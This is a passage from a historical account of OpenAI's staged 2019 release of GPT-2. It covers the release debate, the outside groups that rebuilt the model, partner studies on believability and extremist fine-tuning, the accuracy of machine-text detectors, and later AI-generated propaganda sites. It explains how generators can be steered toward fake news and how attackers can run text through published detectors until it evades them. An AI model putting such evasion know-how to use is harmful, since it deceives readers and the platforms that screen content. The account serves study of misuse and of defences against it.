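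Zelikman wrote his article as a reply to this one, and thanked Zhang, among others, for comments on it. He argued that photographs mostly back up what people have said in words, so people who stop trusting photographs can fall back on the words. If they stop trusting words, they have little else to rely on. He worried most about astroturfing, the practice of faking popular support. Someone had flooded the US Federal Communications Commission with bogus comments against net neutrality, and the fraud was noticeable because the comments had almost the same wording. Having people write each comment individually would have avoided that, but it would have been very expensive. A program like GPT-2 could produce thousands of different short comments for almost nothing.

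Readers who know that such comments exist still can't tell which ones they are. Zelikman considered ways a forum might cope and disliked them all. It could verify every user, which would end anonymity. People could listen only to those they already trusted, which would leave them in echo chambers. Or they could write at greater length than the programs could manage, which would work only until the programs improved.

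Zelikman has the stronger argument. Zhang's remedy works on a single striking fake, like a picture of Vladimir Putin riding a bear, but much less well on many dull ones. Zhang wanted public awareness, but OpenAI did not have to publish the weights to achieve that, since the announcement and its samples had already alarmed many technology reporters. Howard's partial answer was that a tool remains "abstract and mysterious" to people who cannot try it, and that they can't judge what it does or where it fails.

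Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to matter. He pointed to its mistake about the unicorns' horns, and argued that readers forgive nonsense more easily when the prompt is about unicorns who speak English. But he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples. After Alec Radford, the first author of the GPT-2 paper, pointed this out, Zhang added a correction saying that the unselected samples were much closer to the selected ones than he had thought.

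In the end the two men held similar positions. Zhang would have accepted a short delay for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, and he wanted OpenAI to commit to a release date if it thought GPT-2 was one. Zelikman wanted OpenAI to give the model to some non-profit institutions under contract for specified research.

### What the secrecy cost other researchers

On the panel, Anandkumar mainly objected that withholding the model would hurt students and academics in marginalised communities, who have the least access to computing power. She also said it would do little to stop anyone malicious. Howard's arithmetic supports her main objection, since most university groups could not spend $100,000 to check one model.

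The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), one of whose researchers had worked on the Malicious Use report a year earlier, said it could not tell how advanced or frightening GPT-2 was because OpenAI had shown the model to reporters but withheld it from independent researchers. It described the published case for caution as a bullet-point list of general risks, with nothing like a rigorous assessment behind it. It wanted OpenAI to at least give academics full access, and noted that Google's release of BERT had led to a wave of new research in less than six months.

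The criticism of the risk assessment is hard to dispute. On the panel, Askell and Brundage said that OpenAI was being cautious because it was not highly confident that people would do more good than harm with the model. That is a reason to wait, but it shifts the burden of proof, because researchers were used to sharing a model unless somebody showed it was harmful, and OpenAI now wanted some confidence that it was beneficial. Askell and Brundage added that the lab had considered giving access to vetted researchers or companies.

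Several researchers told Shevlane that only wide access could show how risky a model was, because a system this complicated has more abilities and quirks than its makers can find alone. But a doctoral student at Berkeley who believed in open release for this reason laughed as he admitted that by the time everyone has found out whether people can misuse a model, "it's too late".

Some also argued that researchers need the model in order to build defences. Howard thought the only practical answer to machine-written disinformation was to use the same tools to identify it and push back, and that a large community would do this better than a few labs. One researcher at a large academic lab, whom Shevlane interviewed in 2021, called this motivated reasoning. He said that nobody thinks handing out early nuclear technology would have produced great defences against nuclear weapons, and that people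 can probably work around programs that detect fake text. Both positions rest on a guess about whether releasing a model helps attackers or defenders more, which nobody had measured for language models in February 2019.

The EFF also objected to OpenAI calling its decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure", the computer-security term for warning a software maker before publishing a flaw. It argued that there was no maker to warn, because the weak point was society, which can prepare only if it is informed. It added that responsible disclosure ends in publication, and OpenAI had set no date. Howard had also drawn on computer security, in OpenAI's favour, but his argument is compatible with the EFF's because he was defending a warning followed by a pause, not the open-ended pause the EFF objected to.

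Of all the critics, the EFF came closest to answering OpenAI's argument. OpenAI hoped that its caution would set an example for other labs, and the EFF feared that the example would encourage secrecy. Companies already had commercial reasons to withhold their data and code, it wrote, and the expectation of openness was one of the few pressures on them to publish. If a respected lab made withholding look responsible, others might decide that it was acceptable, and research could come to resemble an arms race between corporate giants. Zhang had the same fear. Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Zelikman, admitted to some regret about the "tinkerers" who could have built new things on GPT-2, though he thought the lab had acted responsibly so far. He said that colleagues and outsiders who at first favoured release tended to soften once they had thought about the safety concerns. His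 remark does not address the EFF's worry that companies might cite those concerns without sharing them.

### Who should decide

The EFF doubted that any single organisation could judge the ethics of its own work, and asked labs to consult a wider group of researchers and policy experts before withholding a model. Many of the scientists Shevlane interviewed thought someone else should deal with misuse. A researcher in the United States told him that preventing it was a policy problem, and that researchers have no control over how people use a model. A professor who also worked for a large technology company said that you can stab someone in the eye with a pen, and thought that society decides whether a technology does harm. A doctoral student at a large North American lab found this view barely coherent. He said it treats humanity as one person choosing what to do with a tool, when economic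 incentives that nobody controls drive much of what happens.

Zelikman agreed that researchers could not police themselves and wanted both laws and a larger role for the university boards that review experiments on people. He saw the GPT-2 case as useful practice, a "good toy example" for building up expectations before a more dangerous system arrived.

One researcher on Twitter had praised DeepMind for releasing WaveNet, its realistic speech generator, without any such fuss. Lowe objected that DeepMind had not mentioned ethics in that first release. Some company labs reviewed their research before publishing it, he added, but nobody outside knew what standards they applied. OpenAI seemed to him the only industrial lab considering these questions in public, but he thought it should also discuss them openly instead of collecting comments by email. He proposed a workshop at one of the main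 machine learning conferences and a safety checklist for researchers to complete before releasing their work, modelled on the field's recently adopted reproducibility checklist.

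## Other groups rebuild GPT-2, May to September 2019

Critics of OpenAI had predicted in February 2019 that withholding GPT-2 would be futile because others would soon build the same thing. By the end of September, at least six groups had trained language models about as large as the full GPT-2 or larger. Three of them had put the weights of their largest model online for anyone to download, and three had not. OpenAI had released the second smallest version of GPT-2 in May and the next size up, with 774 million weights, on 20 August. Only the largest, with about 1.5 billion, was still unpublished.

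### Grover, a generator of false news

The first of these groups, from the University of Washington and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, had wanted to study GPT-2. Rowan Zellers, the doctoral student who led the project, told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his team a demonstration of the second or third largest model, but without the weights or any way to change how it picked its words. The team decided to build its own model, starting in April and finishing in late May.

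Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) introduced a model called Grover in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. They copied GPT-2's architecture and trained versions with 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion weights. Their training text was 120 gigabytes of news articles, each with its headline, authors, date and web domain. A user could fill in some of these fields and have Grover write the rest. For example, given a headline linking vaccines to autism, it would write a matching article in the style of a chosen newspaper. Some researchers had thought GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to a propagandist, and Grover removed much of that difficulty.

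The team paid people to rate the trustworthiness of several kinds of articles, 100 of each. Articles from known propaganda sites averaged 2.19 out of 3, and Grover's rewrites of them averaged 2.42. Its imitations of ordinary news scored lower than real articles. Training the largest model took two weeks and about $25,000 of computing, and collecting the articles cost another $10,000.

Grover was also good at detecting articles it had generated. The researchers trained a copy of the largest model to tell 5,000 Grover articles from 5,000 written by people. It classified 92% of new articles correctly, compared with 50% for guessing and 73% for the best detectors built from other models.

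Zellers and colleagues explain this by the way a program chooses words. If it draws from all possible words, it sometimes picks an odd one, and the text becomes less like human writing as it gets longer. To prevent that, programmers usually restrict each choice to the most likely words, for example those that together make up 96% of the probability. But people also use unlikely words. If each word a person writes has a 96% chance of falling in the permitted set, the chance that 100 words in a row all do is 0.96^100, or about 1.7%. A long text without a single unlikely word is therefore suspicious. Grover detects this better than other models because it gives low probability to the same words as the program that wrote the text.

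The 92% accuracy depended on favourable conditions. When the detector had seen only 16 to 256 articles by the largest Grover, it did no better than guessing, unless the researchers added articles by a smaller Grover, which raised its accuracy to about 78%. The smallest detector caught the largest generator only 71% of the time. The test also contained equal numbers of real and fake articles, which the internet presumably does not. Suppose that one article in 100 is machine-written and that the detector is wrong equally often about both kinds. Out of 10,000 articles, it would catch 92 fakes and wrongly flag 792 real ones. Zellers and colleagues wanted people to check the results because the detector could flag real news.

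### The argument that release helps defence

The team published Grover's training code, its smaller generators, and detectors of every size. They did not put the largest generator online at first, but Zellers sent its weights to researchers who emailed him. In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, he wrote that more than 30 research teams had received them.

He gave three reasons for sharing Grover. Its potential harm was limited for now, because detectors caught most of its articles and a propagandist would need a lot of human labour to keep its articles on message. Withholding it would not stop a serious attacker, who could find $35,000 and would probably train a bigger model. Researchers also needed the weights to prepare defences, since an online demonstration would either fail to prevent misuse or get in the way of their work.

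The third reason is weaker than it looks, because the team had published its detectors without publishing the largest generator. A defender who only wants to screen articles does not need the generator. Researchers do need it to produce new kinds of fake text and test other ways of choosing words, but the team met that need by sending them the weights privately. Shevlane adds that an attacker might recover the generator from the published detector, which is an adapted version of it. Zellers accepted in their interview that detectors would help only if websites installed them and readers cared whether news was real.

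Zellers disagreed with OpenAI about the danger, and Shevlane had the impression that Zellers would have been happy to publish the largest model straight away. He held back because other language researchers found such models worrying and he thought that full release might "rub people the wrong way". He checked applicants only lightly, by searching for their names on Google, and a university email address helped. He called the arrangement far from ideal, partly because his team had made up the rules itself, and suggested that reviewers on a public archive might one day vote on whether to release a model. In September the team put the largest Grover online as well, reasoning that several other large models were already public.

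### Connor Leahy changes his mind

On 6 June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the largest GPT-2. He had already published two smaller models, and he planned to release this one on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that he had spent about 200 hours on the project, mostly in April and May, and 600 to 800 euros of his own money. He had never worked with this type of network before, but he told Shevlane that OpenAI's published code gave him about 80% of what he needed. Google provided free computing, which Leahy valued at around $43,000, through its TensorFlow Research Cloud programme. He had nearly given up when the programme's staff asked for feedback on their machines. He mentioned what he was trying to do and what he lacked, and they offered him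 a far more powerful system.

Leahy wanted to copy GPT-2 partly because OpenAI had withheld it. He had admired the lab but assumed it was now hoarding information out of greed. He also thought of himself as a hacker, so forbidden things were more enticing to him. He guessed that the apparent danger would put off established researchers, but to him it made copying GPT-2 "much cooler".

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published his post, and by the next day he was on a video call with Jack Clark, its policy director, and some of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark described the possible misuses in more detail than the February announcement had, with examples such as Russia's disinformation on social media when it annexed Crimea. Leahy was pleased that Clark had taken the trouble and came away more worried about misuse, but he still meant to release the model.

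Buck Shlegeris, who changed Leahy's mind, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe and whose work Leahy admired. Shlegeris told him that the direct effects of releasing GPT-2 would probably not be very bad, but that it would set a bad example. Some day a lab might build a far more dangerous system and need time to make it safe, and it would be less likely to take that time if it expected rivals to rush ahead and other researchers to mock it. OpenAI's caution was an early attempt to make waiting normal.

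Leahy agreed at once. He did not want to be the famous first person to break the new custom, and he described the existing custom as "publish everything or we will make fun of you". On 13 June he announced that he would keep the model to himself. Clark had argued from the harm GPT-2 could do, which Leahy could doubt, but Shlegeris's argument held even if GPT-2 was harmless, as long as Leahy cared about what labs would do later, and he already did. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, so he did not come to oppose release in general.

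The model turned out to be much worse than Leahy had believed. In a short *Addendum* published the same day, he admitted to several beginner's mistakes. He had let training text get into his test text and had used measures whose mathematics he did not understand. OpenAI helped him test the model properly. On LAMBADA, a test that depends on long passages, its perplexity was 109.47 against GPT-2's 8.63, where lower is better, and this was also worse than the best result published before GPT-2. He doubted that his model was as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He still did not release it, because somebody might save money by starting from it and because releasing it would have undercut his message.

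Zellers had shared Leahy's original post on Twitter as a sign that staged release was not working, since even an undergraduate could copy GPT-2. The proper scores made it poor evidence for that, because Leahy's model fell far short of GPT-2 even though he had as much computing power as OpenAI and had followed its paper closely. Zellers thought Leahy had done nearly everything right but had used too little text and probably some wrong settings, and would have got much better results with another month and more money.

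### OpenGPT-2

On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released the second-largest GPT-2 model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published a replica of the largest. They had wanted to study GPT-2 but had not got access from OpenAI. They also thought other researchers should have an open version to compare new models with.

In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues said they had adapted Grover's published code and kept most of its settings. OpenAI had not released WebText, so they collected their own version by following its recipe, and also dropped very short pages. They could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's, and they tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers without success. Theirs was the first model close to the one OpenAI was withholding that anyone could download. On most tests it did slightly worse than the largest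 GPT-2 and better than the second largest.

They also published the text collection. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) described new interest in it after chatbots became popular.

Gokaslan and Cohen presented their work as a test of OpenAI's policy. They argued that if two students with no experience of language models could rebuild GPT-2, an overwhelming number of other people could too. Readers were less sure, because the post at first valued the computing at $500,000. One replied that "you can too" applied only to people with half a million dollars to spare.

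The $500,000 figure covered the whole project. Google had given the students free computing, as it had Leahy, and they trained ten versions of the model with different data and settings. The first was the best, so most of the computing was wasted. The students later removed the figure from their post as misleading and put the cost of training the model once at about $50,000, which is consistent with $500,000 for ten runs. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone who skipped the experiments and was willing to wait more than a month could do it for under $10,000, though nobody had demonstrated this. The cost of a single run matched Jeremy Howard's February estimate, but the students' trial and error, which Google funded, cost far more than he had allowed for.

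Even the lowest cost estimate assumes that the builder has working code and good settings. The students got both from Zellers and his colleagues on the Grover team, who had respected OpenAI's wishes about the largest weights. But the training code the team published made it much easier for someone else to disregard those wishes.

### Salesforce releases CTRL

In September a team at Salesforce, a business software company, released a model slightly bigger than GPT-2. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, described it as the largest language model yet made public, with 1.63 billion weights. They trained it on 140 gigabytes of text and marked each passage with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, a collection of product reviews or a particular Reddit forum. A user who begins with one of these codes, or with a web address, gets text in the style of that source. When the team gave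 CTRL the same made-up CNN address with different years in it, the model wrote about George W. Bush for 2007, Barack Obama for 2014 and Donald Trump for 2018. Like Grover, CTRL was easier to direct than GPT-2, and so easier to misuse for a particular purpose.

Keskar and colleagues' first reason for releasing everything was that science depends on openness and replicability. They also rejected self-policing by researchers, citing a historical study that found voluntary moratoriums to be a poor way to govern technologies with many uses. In a blog post, the team added an argument like Zellers's, that well-meaning researchers need such tools to guard against bad uses.

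Before releasing CTRL, the team also consulted experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit to which OpenAI belongs, and tried to imagine how people might misuse the model. It published a code of conduct, which it admitted had no legal force, and asked users to describe by email how they were using CTRL. These precautions were more than most labs took in 2019, but Keskar and colleagues did not report what the outside experts advised or what finding would have stopped the release. They did not contact OpenAI's policy team. Their argument about moratoriums has the same flaw as other claims that restraint never works, because this moratorium depended on the restraint of several groups, including Salesforce.

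### Who followed OpenAI's schedule

Several groups that could have released similar models chose not to. Hugging Face, then a small company that made a chatbot, had trained its own version of GPT-2 and was known for sharing its work. In May it announced that it would publish nothing larger than OpenAI had. One of its staff told Shevlane that the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2 that going first would have been unfair, and that it expected OpenAI to publish soon anyway. AI21, an Israeli company, thought that OpenAI exaggerated the risk of fake news and doubted that anyone could suppress the technology, but withheld its model out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the question. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard, who trained a model with 1.4 billion weights to study detection, also withheld theirs.

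In August the chip company Nvidia announced Megatron, a model with 8.3 billion weights, more than five times as many as GPT-2. Nvidia published the code but not the weights. Cameron, the senior member of OpenAI whom Shevlane interviewed, said that this was to avoid bad publicity. But Cameron belonged to a rival lab and had an interest in believing that OpenAI had changed how companies behaved. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that staged release had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent. This is at least consistent with Nvidia not sharing OpenAI's worries.

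Larger companies behaved similarly over the following months. In January 2020 Google described a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights but did not release them, citing safety and bias. Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion weights and withheld it, which Cameron attributed to concerns about text generation. Microsoft released another chatbot without the small piece of code that produces the replies, though substitutes were easy to find and one of the researchers linked to them. Shevlane could not get interviews with any of these teams.

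He suggests that companies found it easier to hold back because they review papers before publication and can tell their researchers what to do. They also employ lawyers, press officers and policy staff to consider the risks of publishing. A university has less control over what its researchers publish. There were exceptions on both sides. Salesforce released its model, and Leahy withheld his although nobody could order him to. The pattern also does not show that the companies thought GPT-2 dangerous, since the reasons they gave, or that others gave for them, were mostly courtesy and reputation.

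### Why Google and Nvidia helped

Grover, Leahy's model, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL all ran on Google's cloud computers, and the Grover and CTRL teams both thanked the same Google manager, Zak Stone, for help. Shevlane thinks this was no coincidence. Engineers have to write the training code for a very large model for a particular kind of chip. Google rents out its own chips, called TPUs, and anyone building on a model trained on TPUs will find it easiest to rent some too.

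According to Gokaslan, Google gave researchers free computing so that they would publish papers that only its chips, called TPUs, made practical. Companies that wanted to do the same would then have to pay. For a while in 2019, training something like GPT-2 took far less programming on TPUs than on Nvidia's graphics processors. Leahy's theory was that someone at Google found the whole thing funny, but Gokaslan's seems more likely. After the fuss over Leahy, though, the Google team asked the Brown students to release their model quietly.

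Nvidia responded with the Megatron code, which showed how to split the training of a huge model across many graphics processors and so gave customers a reason to buy more of them. Publishing the weights would have added little to sales and might have caused a scandal, so Nvidia could withhold them, as OpenAI had, and lose almost nothing. Gokaslan thought a high school student with this code and enough money could train such a model. OpenAI had asked its competitors for patience, but the companies that sold computing power earned more when people copied GPT-2.

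### How long the delay lasted

The table lists the groups that trained a model roughly as large as the full GPT-2, or larger. The cost for CTRL is estimated from the hourly price that the Grover team paid, since both models took about two weeks to train on the same number of Google's chips.

| Group | Announced in 2019 | Weights | Value of computing | Largest weights public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
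| Washington and Allen Institute (Grover) | Late May | 1.5 billion | $25,000 | September |
| Connor Leahy | 6 June | 1.5 billion | $43,000 | No |
| Facebook and Harvard | June | 1.4 billion | – | No |
| Nvidia (Megatron) | August | 8.3 billion | – | No |
| Brown students (OpenGPT-2) | 22 August | 1.5 billion | $50,000 for one run | 22 August |
| Salesforce (CTRL) | September | 1.63 billion | About $25,000 | September |

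The critics were right about the cost of copying GPT-2 but underestimated how long it would take. One had predicted that a competent person could do it in a month or two. A skilled group took more than three months to announce a comparable model, and a little over six months passed before the public could download one. OpenAI's delay did not stop a government or company willing to spend $50,000 and hire a few engineers. It affected people who could run a finished model but not build one, such as spammers.

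OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 on 5 November. It said that it had kept to its original plan, even though others had released larger models since August, in order to give the field a complete test case. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the number of similar models had contributed to the decision.

Shevlane estimates that a malicious user could have downloaded something similar to the full GPT-2 after about four to seven months. He does not explain the range, but the upper end fits the release of CTRL in September, and the lower end presumably allows for the weeks after Grover's announcement, when a plausible name and email address might have been enough to get the weights of its largest model. He judges the staged release a partial success, because several groups waited for OpenAI while others knowingly undermined it.

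## What was learned about misuse before the full release in November 2019

While other groups rebuilt GPT-2, OpenAI released it in four steps over nine months and gathered evidence on whether people would misuse it.

| Month in 2019 | Weights of the model released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four models, part of the WebText dataset, a simple detector |
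| August | 774 million | The first version of a report on the release, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a stronger detector |

Releasing the models in stages gave OpenAI time to study each one before publishing the next, and Solaiman and colleagues hoped it would also give people time to become more sceptical of what they read. In August, OpenAI said it planned to publish the largest model in a few months, but that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model could change the plan. It did not say how bad a finding would have to be to change the plan.

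### The partners and their terms

OpenAI gave four institutions early access to the larger models. Researchers at Cornell University studied whether readers believed news stories that GPT-2 had written, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use it. A team at the University of Oregon tested the model for bias, and researchers at the University of Texas at Austin examined whether fine-tuning makes GPT-2's text harder to detect. Some partners received the model itself under a legal agreement, and others could generate text through a secure interface.

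Under the standard agreement, a partner paid nothing but could use the model only for approved research, and could not share it or make money from it. The partner had to update OpenAI every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submission. The partner also needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. Negotiating these agreements took a lot of work, and Solaiman and colleagues suggested that labs might in future vet a researcher once for several models.

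Outside researchers studying the risk therefore needed permission from OpenAI, whose release decision depended on their results. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds, but it decided what counted as a safety problem.

### Whether readers believed GPT-2

Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, and Miles McCain, founder of the group Politiwatch, gave three sizes of GPT-2 the opening of a real *New York Times* article. Each model generated 20 continuations. Kreps and McCain picked the three or four most readable from each set and asked people whether they were credible. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. They found the two larger models' stories credible about 75% of the time, a rate statistically similar to that for the real articles. In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible and 83% found the real ones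 credible.

Choosing the best few of 20 outputs reasonably imitates a propagandist with an editor, but it shows each model only at its best. A spammer who wants thousands of articles cannot read them all. For a follow-up, OpenAI used each model to generate 300 stories from the first sentence of a *Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and other stray text, and nobody chose among the results.

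Kreps and McCain recruited 200 people online for each model and gave each person a different story. Readers rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4 each, and the researchers rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10, so a reader who answered 3 to every question gave a score of 7. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the last two could have been due to chance, though Kreps and McCain expected a larger sample to confirm it.

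Readers noticed mistakes but often excused them. One complained that the story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. Others saw errors or missing sources and still rated the story highly because it seemed plausible. Several suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that a machine had written it.

OpenAI drew opposite lessons from this research within three months. In August it wrote that the first Cornell results, along with those on Grover, made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November it said the follow-up made it more inclined to release the largest GPT-2 model, because readers found its text scarcely more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter model. OpenAI had compared GPT-2 with a newspaper in August, but in November it compared the largest model with the one it had just released. The second comparison is the right one for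 deciding on a single release, but a lab that always compares a new model with its last release can justify every release, however large the total change.

Kreps and McCain later published the work in a journal with Miles Brundage of OpenAI as a co-author. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) reported that people largely could not tell the model's text from human writing, but that reading it did little to change their views on policy. Kreps and McCain did not find this very reassuring. They pointed out in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* that Russia's Internet Research Agency had tried to entrench Americans' existing views in 2016, not to change them. Propagandists can also produce so much noise that people stop listening to anyone. Kreps and McCain approved of OpenAI's delay.

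### Training GPT-2 on extremist texts

The Middlebury team tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to their own beliefs. The researchers collected manifestos by white supremacists who had carried out or attempted mass shootings, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, anarchist magazines and books, and Marxist-Leninist works by Lenin, Mao and others. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each set and had each copy generate roughly 50 texts beginning "The greatest danger facing the world today is".

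Nobody has a reliable measure of ideology, so the team looked for words that were unusually frequent in the output of each copy of GPT-2 and used a program to sort the output by topic. The copies had picked up the vocabulary of the texts they were trained on, and their output fell into fairly clear ideological groups. But the copy trained on white supremacist texts once attacked Christianity, apparently because one manifesto had presented such arguments to rebut them.

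This showed that a group with a modest collection of texts could make GPT-2 express the group's views, but not that the output would recruit anyone. The jihadist sample that the team printed is barely coherent. The researchers thought coherence might not matter much, since extremists often just want to fill the comments under a popular video with their side's opinions.

They also ran a small test of Grover's online detector. It missed most of the fine-tuned text but almost never flagged human text, and they argued that this made it useful despite the misses. If a detector wrongly flags one human text in 10,000 and catches only 2% of machine-written texts, an account with 1,000 human posts would usually have none flagged, while an automated account with as many posts would have about 20. The method works only for someone who can see which posts come from the same account, such as the company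 running the site.

### Detecting machine-written text

OpenAI built a simple detector that compared the frequencies of words and word pairs in GPT-2's output with those in web pages, and tested it on an even mix of the two. When GPT-2 could choose any word, the detector identified the source correctly 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. When OpenAI limited each choice to the 40 most likely words, the detector's accuracy rose to 97% for the smallest model and 93% for the largest.

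The opposite is true of human readers. Solaiman and colleagues cite an experiment by Daphne Ippolito and others in which people had the most trouble spotting text generated with this kind of restriction on word choice, presumably because it contains fewer odd words. Someone running a fake news site would therefore have to choose, to some extent, between fooling readers and fooling software.

OpenAI built its best detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. It identified the largest GPT-2's text about 95% of the time and consistently beat detectors built from GPT-2 models of the same size. This partly contradicted the conclusion Zellers and colleagues had drawn from Grover, that a generator is the best detector of its own text. The result suggests that defenders mostly need a large supply of the generator's output, which a lab can publish without the weights,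 though they still need the weights to prepare for fine-tuned versions.

A detector that is right 95% of the time falls short of the 99.9% or more that OpenAI had estimated in August a working system would need. The detector reached 95% on passages of several hundred words, but its accuracy fell below about 90% on texts shorter than 70 words, which include many comments and reviews. Another OpenAI detector, which used the probabilities that the original GPT-2 gave to the words in a text, was right 83% to 85% of the time, but only 76% when the text came from a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. OpenAI concluded that websites would also need human judgement and other clues, such as how many accounts share an internet address. It published the RoBERTa detector even though it admitted that this would help people evade it.

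### The search for actual misuse

OpenAI's staff also watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. They divided possible abusers into people with few skills, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies.

OpenAI staff found some people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but these people seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the staff saw no sign that anyone had begun writing the code. The discussion had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to media attention after the February announcement, so OpenAI's own warning had probably prompted some of the interest. In November the company reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

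The lack of strong evidence of misuse is only weak evidence that GPT-2 was safe. State agencies do not plan their campaigns on public forums, and a successful spammer would have had no reason to announce it. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that state groups were very hard to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The 774-million-parameter model had also been public for only 11 weeks when OpenAI released the largest one.

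The lack of misuse is weak evidence about whether the delay was necessary. People could not misuse OpenAI's largest model while OpenAI was withholding it, so the lack of misuse might mean that the model was harmless or that the policy worked. OpenAI's partners had shown that GPT-2 could write believable stories and extremist slogans in a test, but they had not shown that it would do damage.

OpenAI was also judging its own decision. It ran the monitoring and the main detection tests, and nine of the report's 15 authors worked there. After months of mockery, it had reasons to want to find that the danger had been real in February and was manageable by November. It did publish awkward results, including the 74% detector and the Middlebury study, but no outside body reviewed the decision.

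### Whether publishing helps defenders more than attackers

Zellers and the Salesforce team had argued that researchers need to publish text generators so that others can build defences. People in computer security often make this argument about software flaws. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, both then at Oxford, asked whether it carries over to AI. They argue that publication helps an attacker who could not have obtained the knowledge otherwise and who can use it once it is public. A rich state may be able to build its own text generator, and a person with no technical skill may be unable to run one. The people in between gain most, and Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A lab changes who falls within it by choosing what to publish.

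OpenAI's monitoring looks somewhat better because the state agencies that were hardest to observe also had the least need for its weights. Forum users and spammers had more to gain from the release, and OpenAI's staff had some chance of noticing them.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because every lab could make the same excuse. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. That is a sensible rule for setting a field's norms, but a lab that follows it alone may achieve very little.

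They ask three questions about the defenders: whether publication tells them something new, whether a remedy exists, and how hard it is to put the remedy everywhere it is needed. The answers support publishing software flaws. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes the problem completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers may well find the flaw anyway, so secrecy gains little. By contrast, in 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks.

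They argue that the misuse of AI is often more like the problem with the locks. In a recent case, criminals used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud depended on people recognising one another by voice, which no software update can change. Warning people to distrust what they read may also make them stop believing things that are true. Detectors help only partly. An attacker can run text through a published detector and keep whatever passes, and checking telephone calls for fake voices would mean monitoring the calls.

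They also note that the defender is often a company like Facebook, which can do its own research and so learns less from other people's. They tentatively conclude that publishing will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their analysis leaves out the other benefits of open science, which might still outweigh the harm.

Their point about companies like Facebook is the least convincing part of the argument. Universities and small websites also defend people against fake text, but could not afford to build a GPT-2. Still, the Cornell and Middlebury teams did useful work on the larger models without OpenAI publishing them, so a lab can provide some of the defensive benefit by sharing privately. The difficulty is reaching enough teams. OpenAI's negotiations produced four partners, while Zellers reached more than 30 research teams by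 email.

### AI-written disinformation since GPT-2

Solaiman and colleagues wrote in 2019 that language models still needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing text consistently. Propagandists have since found this much easier. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Its operators copied articles from other sites almost word for word until September 2023, when they began using a model to rewrite them. They published one article with a note saying that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

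After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its more active period before, and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the rewritten articles were as persuasive as the old ones. Wack and colleagues could not rule out the effect of other changes at the site, and they do not know what the site cost to run. Still, the case is close to what OpenAI warned about in February 2019, when it had no example to offer.

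The finding that GPT-2's articles hardly changed anyone's views is less reassuring now that models can hold a conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than human experts who had researched their subjects and could win £1,000 bonuses. The systems were also about three times as good as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity. These experiments tested live conversation, so they do not overturn the result for fake articles.

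Investigators have caught some campaigns because their operators were careless. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that imitated news outlets for a pro-Russian campaign. On 50 of the sites they found traces of the instructions to the model. One article still contained a ten-point checklist that included condemning the French and Ukrainian presidents and writing positively about Vladimir Putin.

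The team tried to identify the model the operators had used by having seven models rewrite the articles and measuring how much the text changed, because models tend to alter machine-written text less than human writing. The results pointed to Meta's Llama 3 family, whose weights anyone can download, and possibly to models from the French company Mistral.

Critics of OpenAI predicted in 2019 that a government that wanted to spread disinformation would train its own model. The people behind DC Weekly and the French sites instead relied on models that AI companies had made available. More careful operators may have their own models and leave no such traces.

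## Ethics review reaches AI conferences, 2019 to 2021

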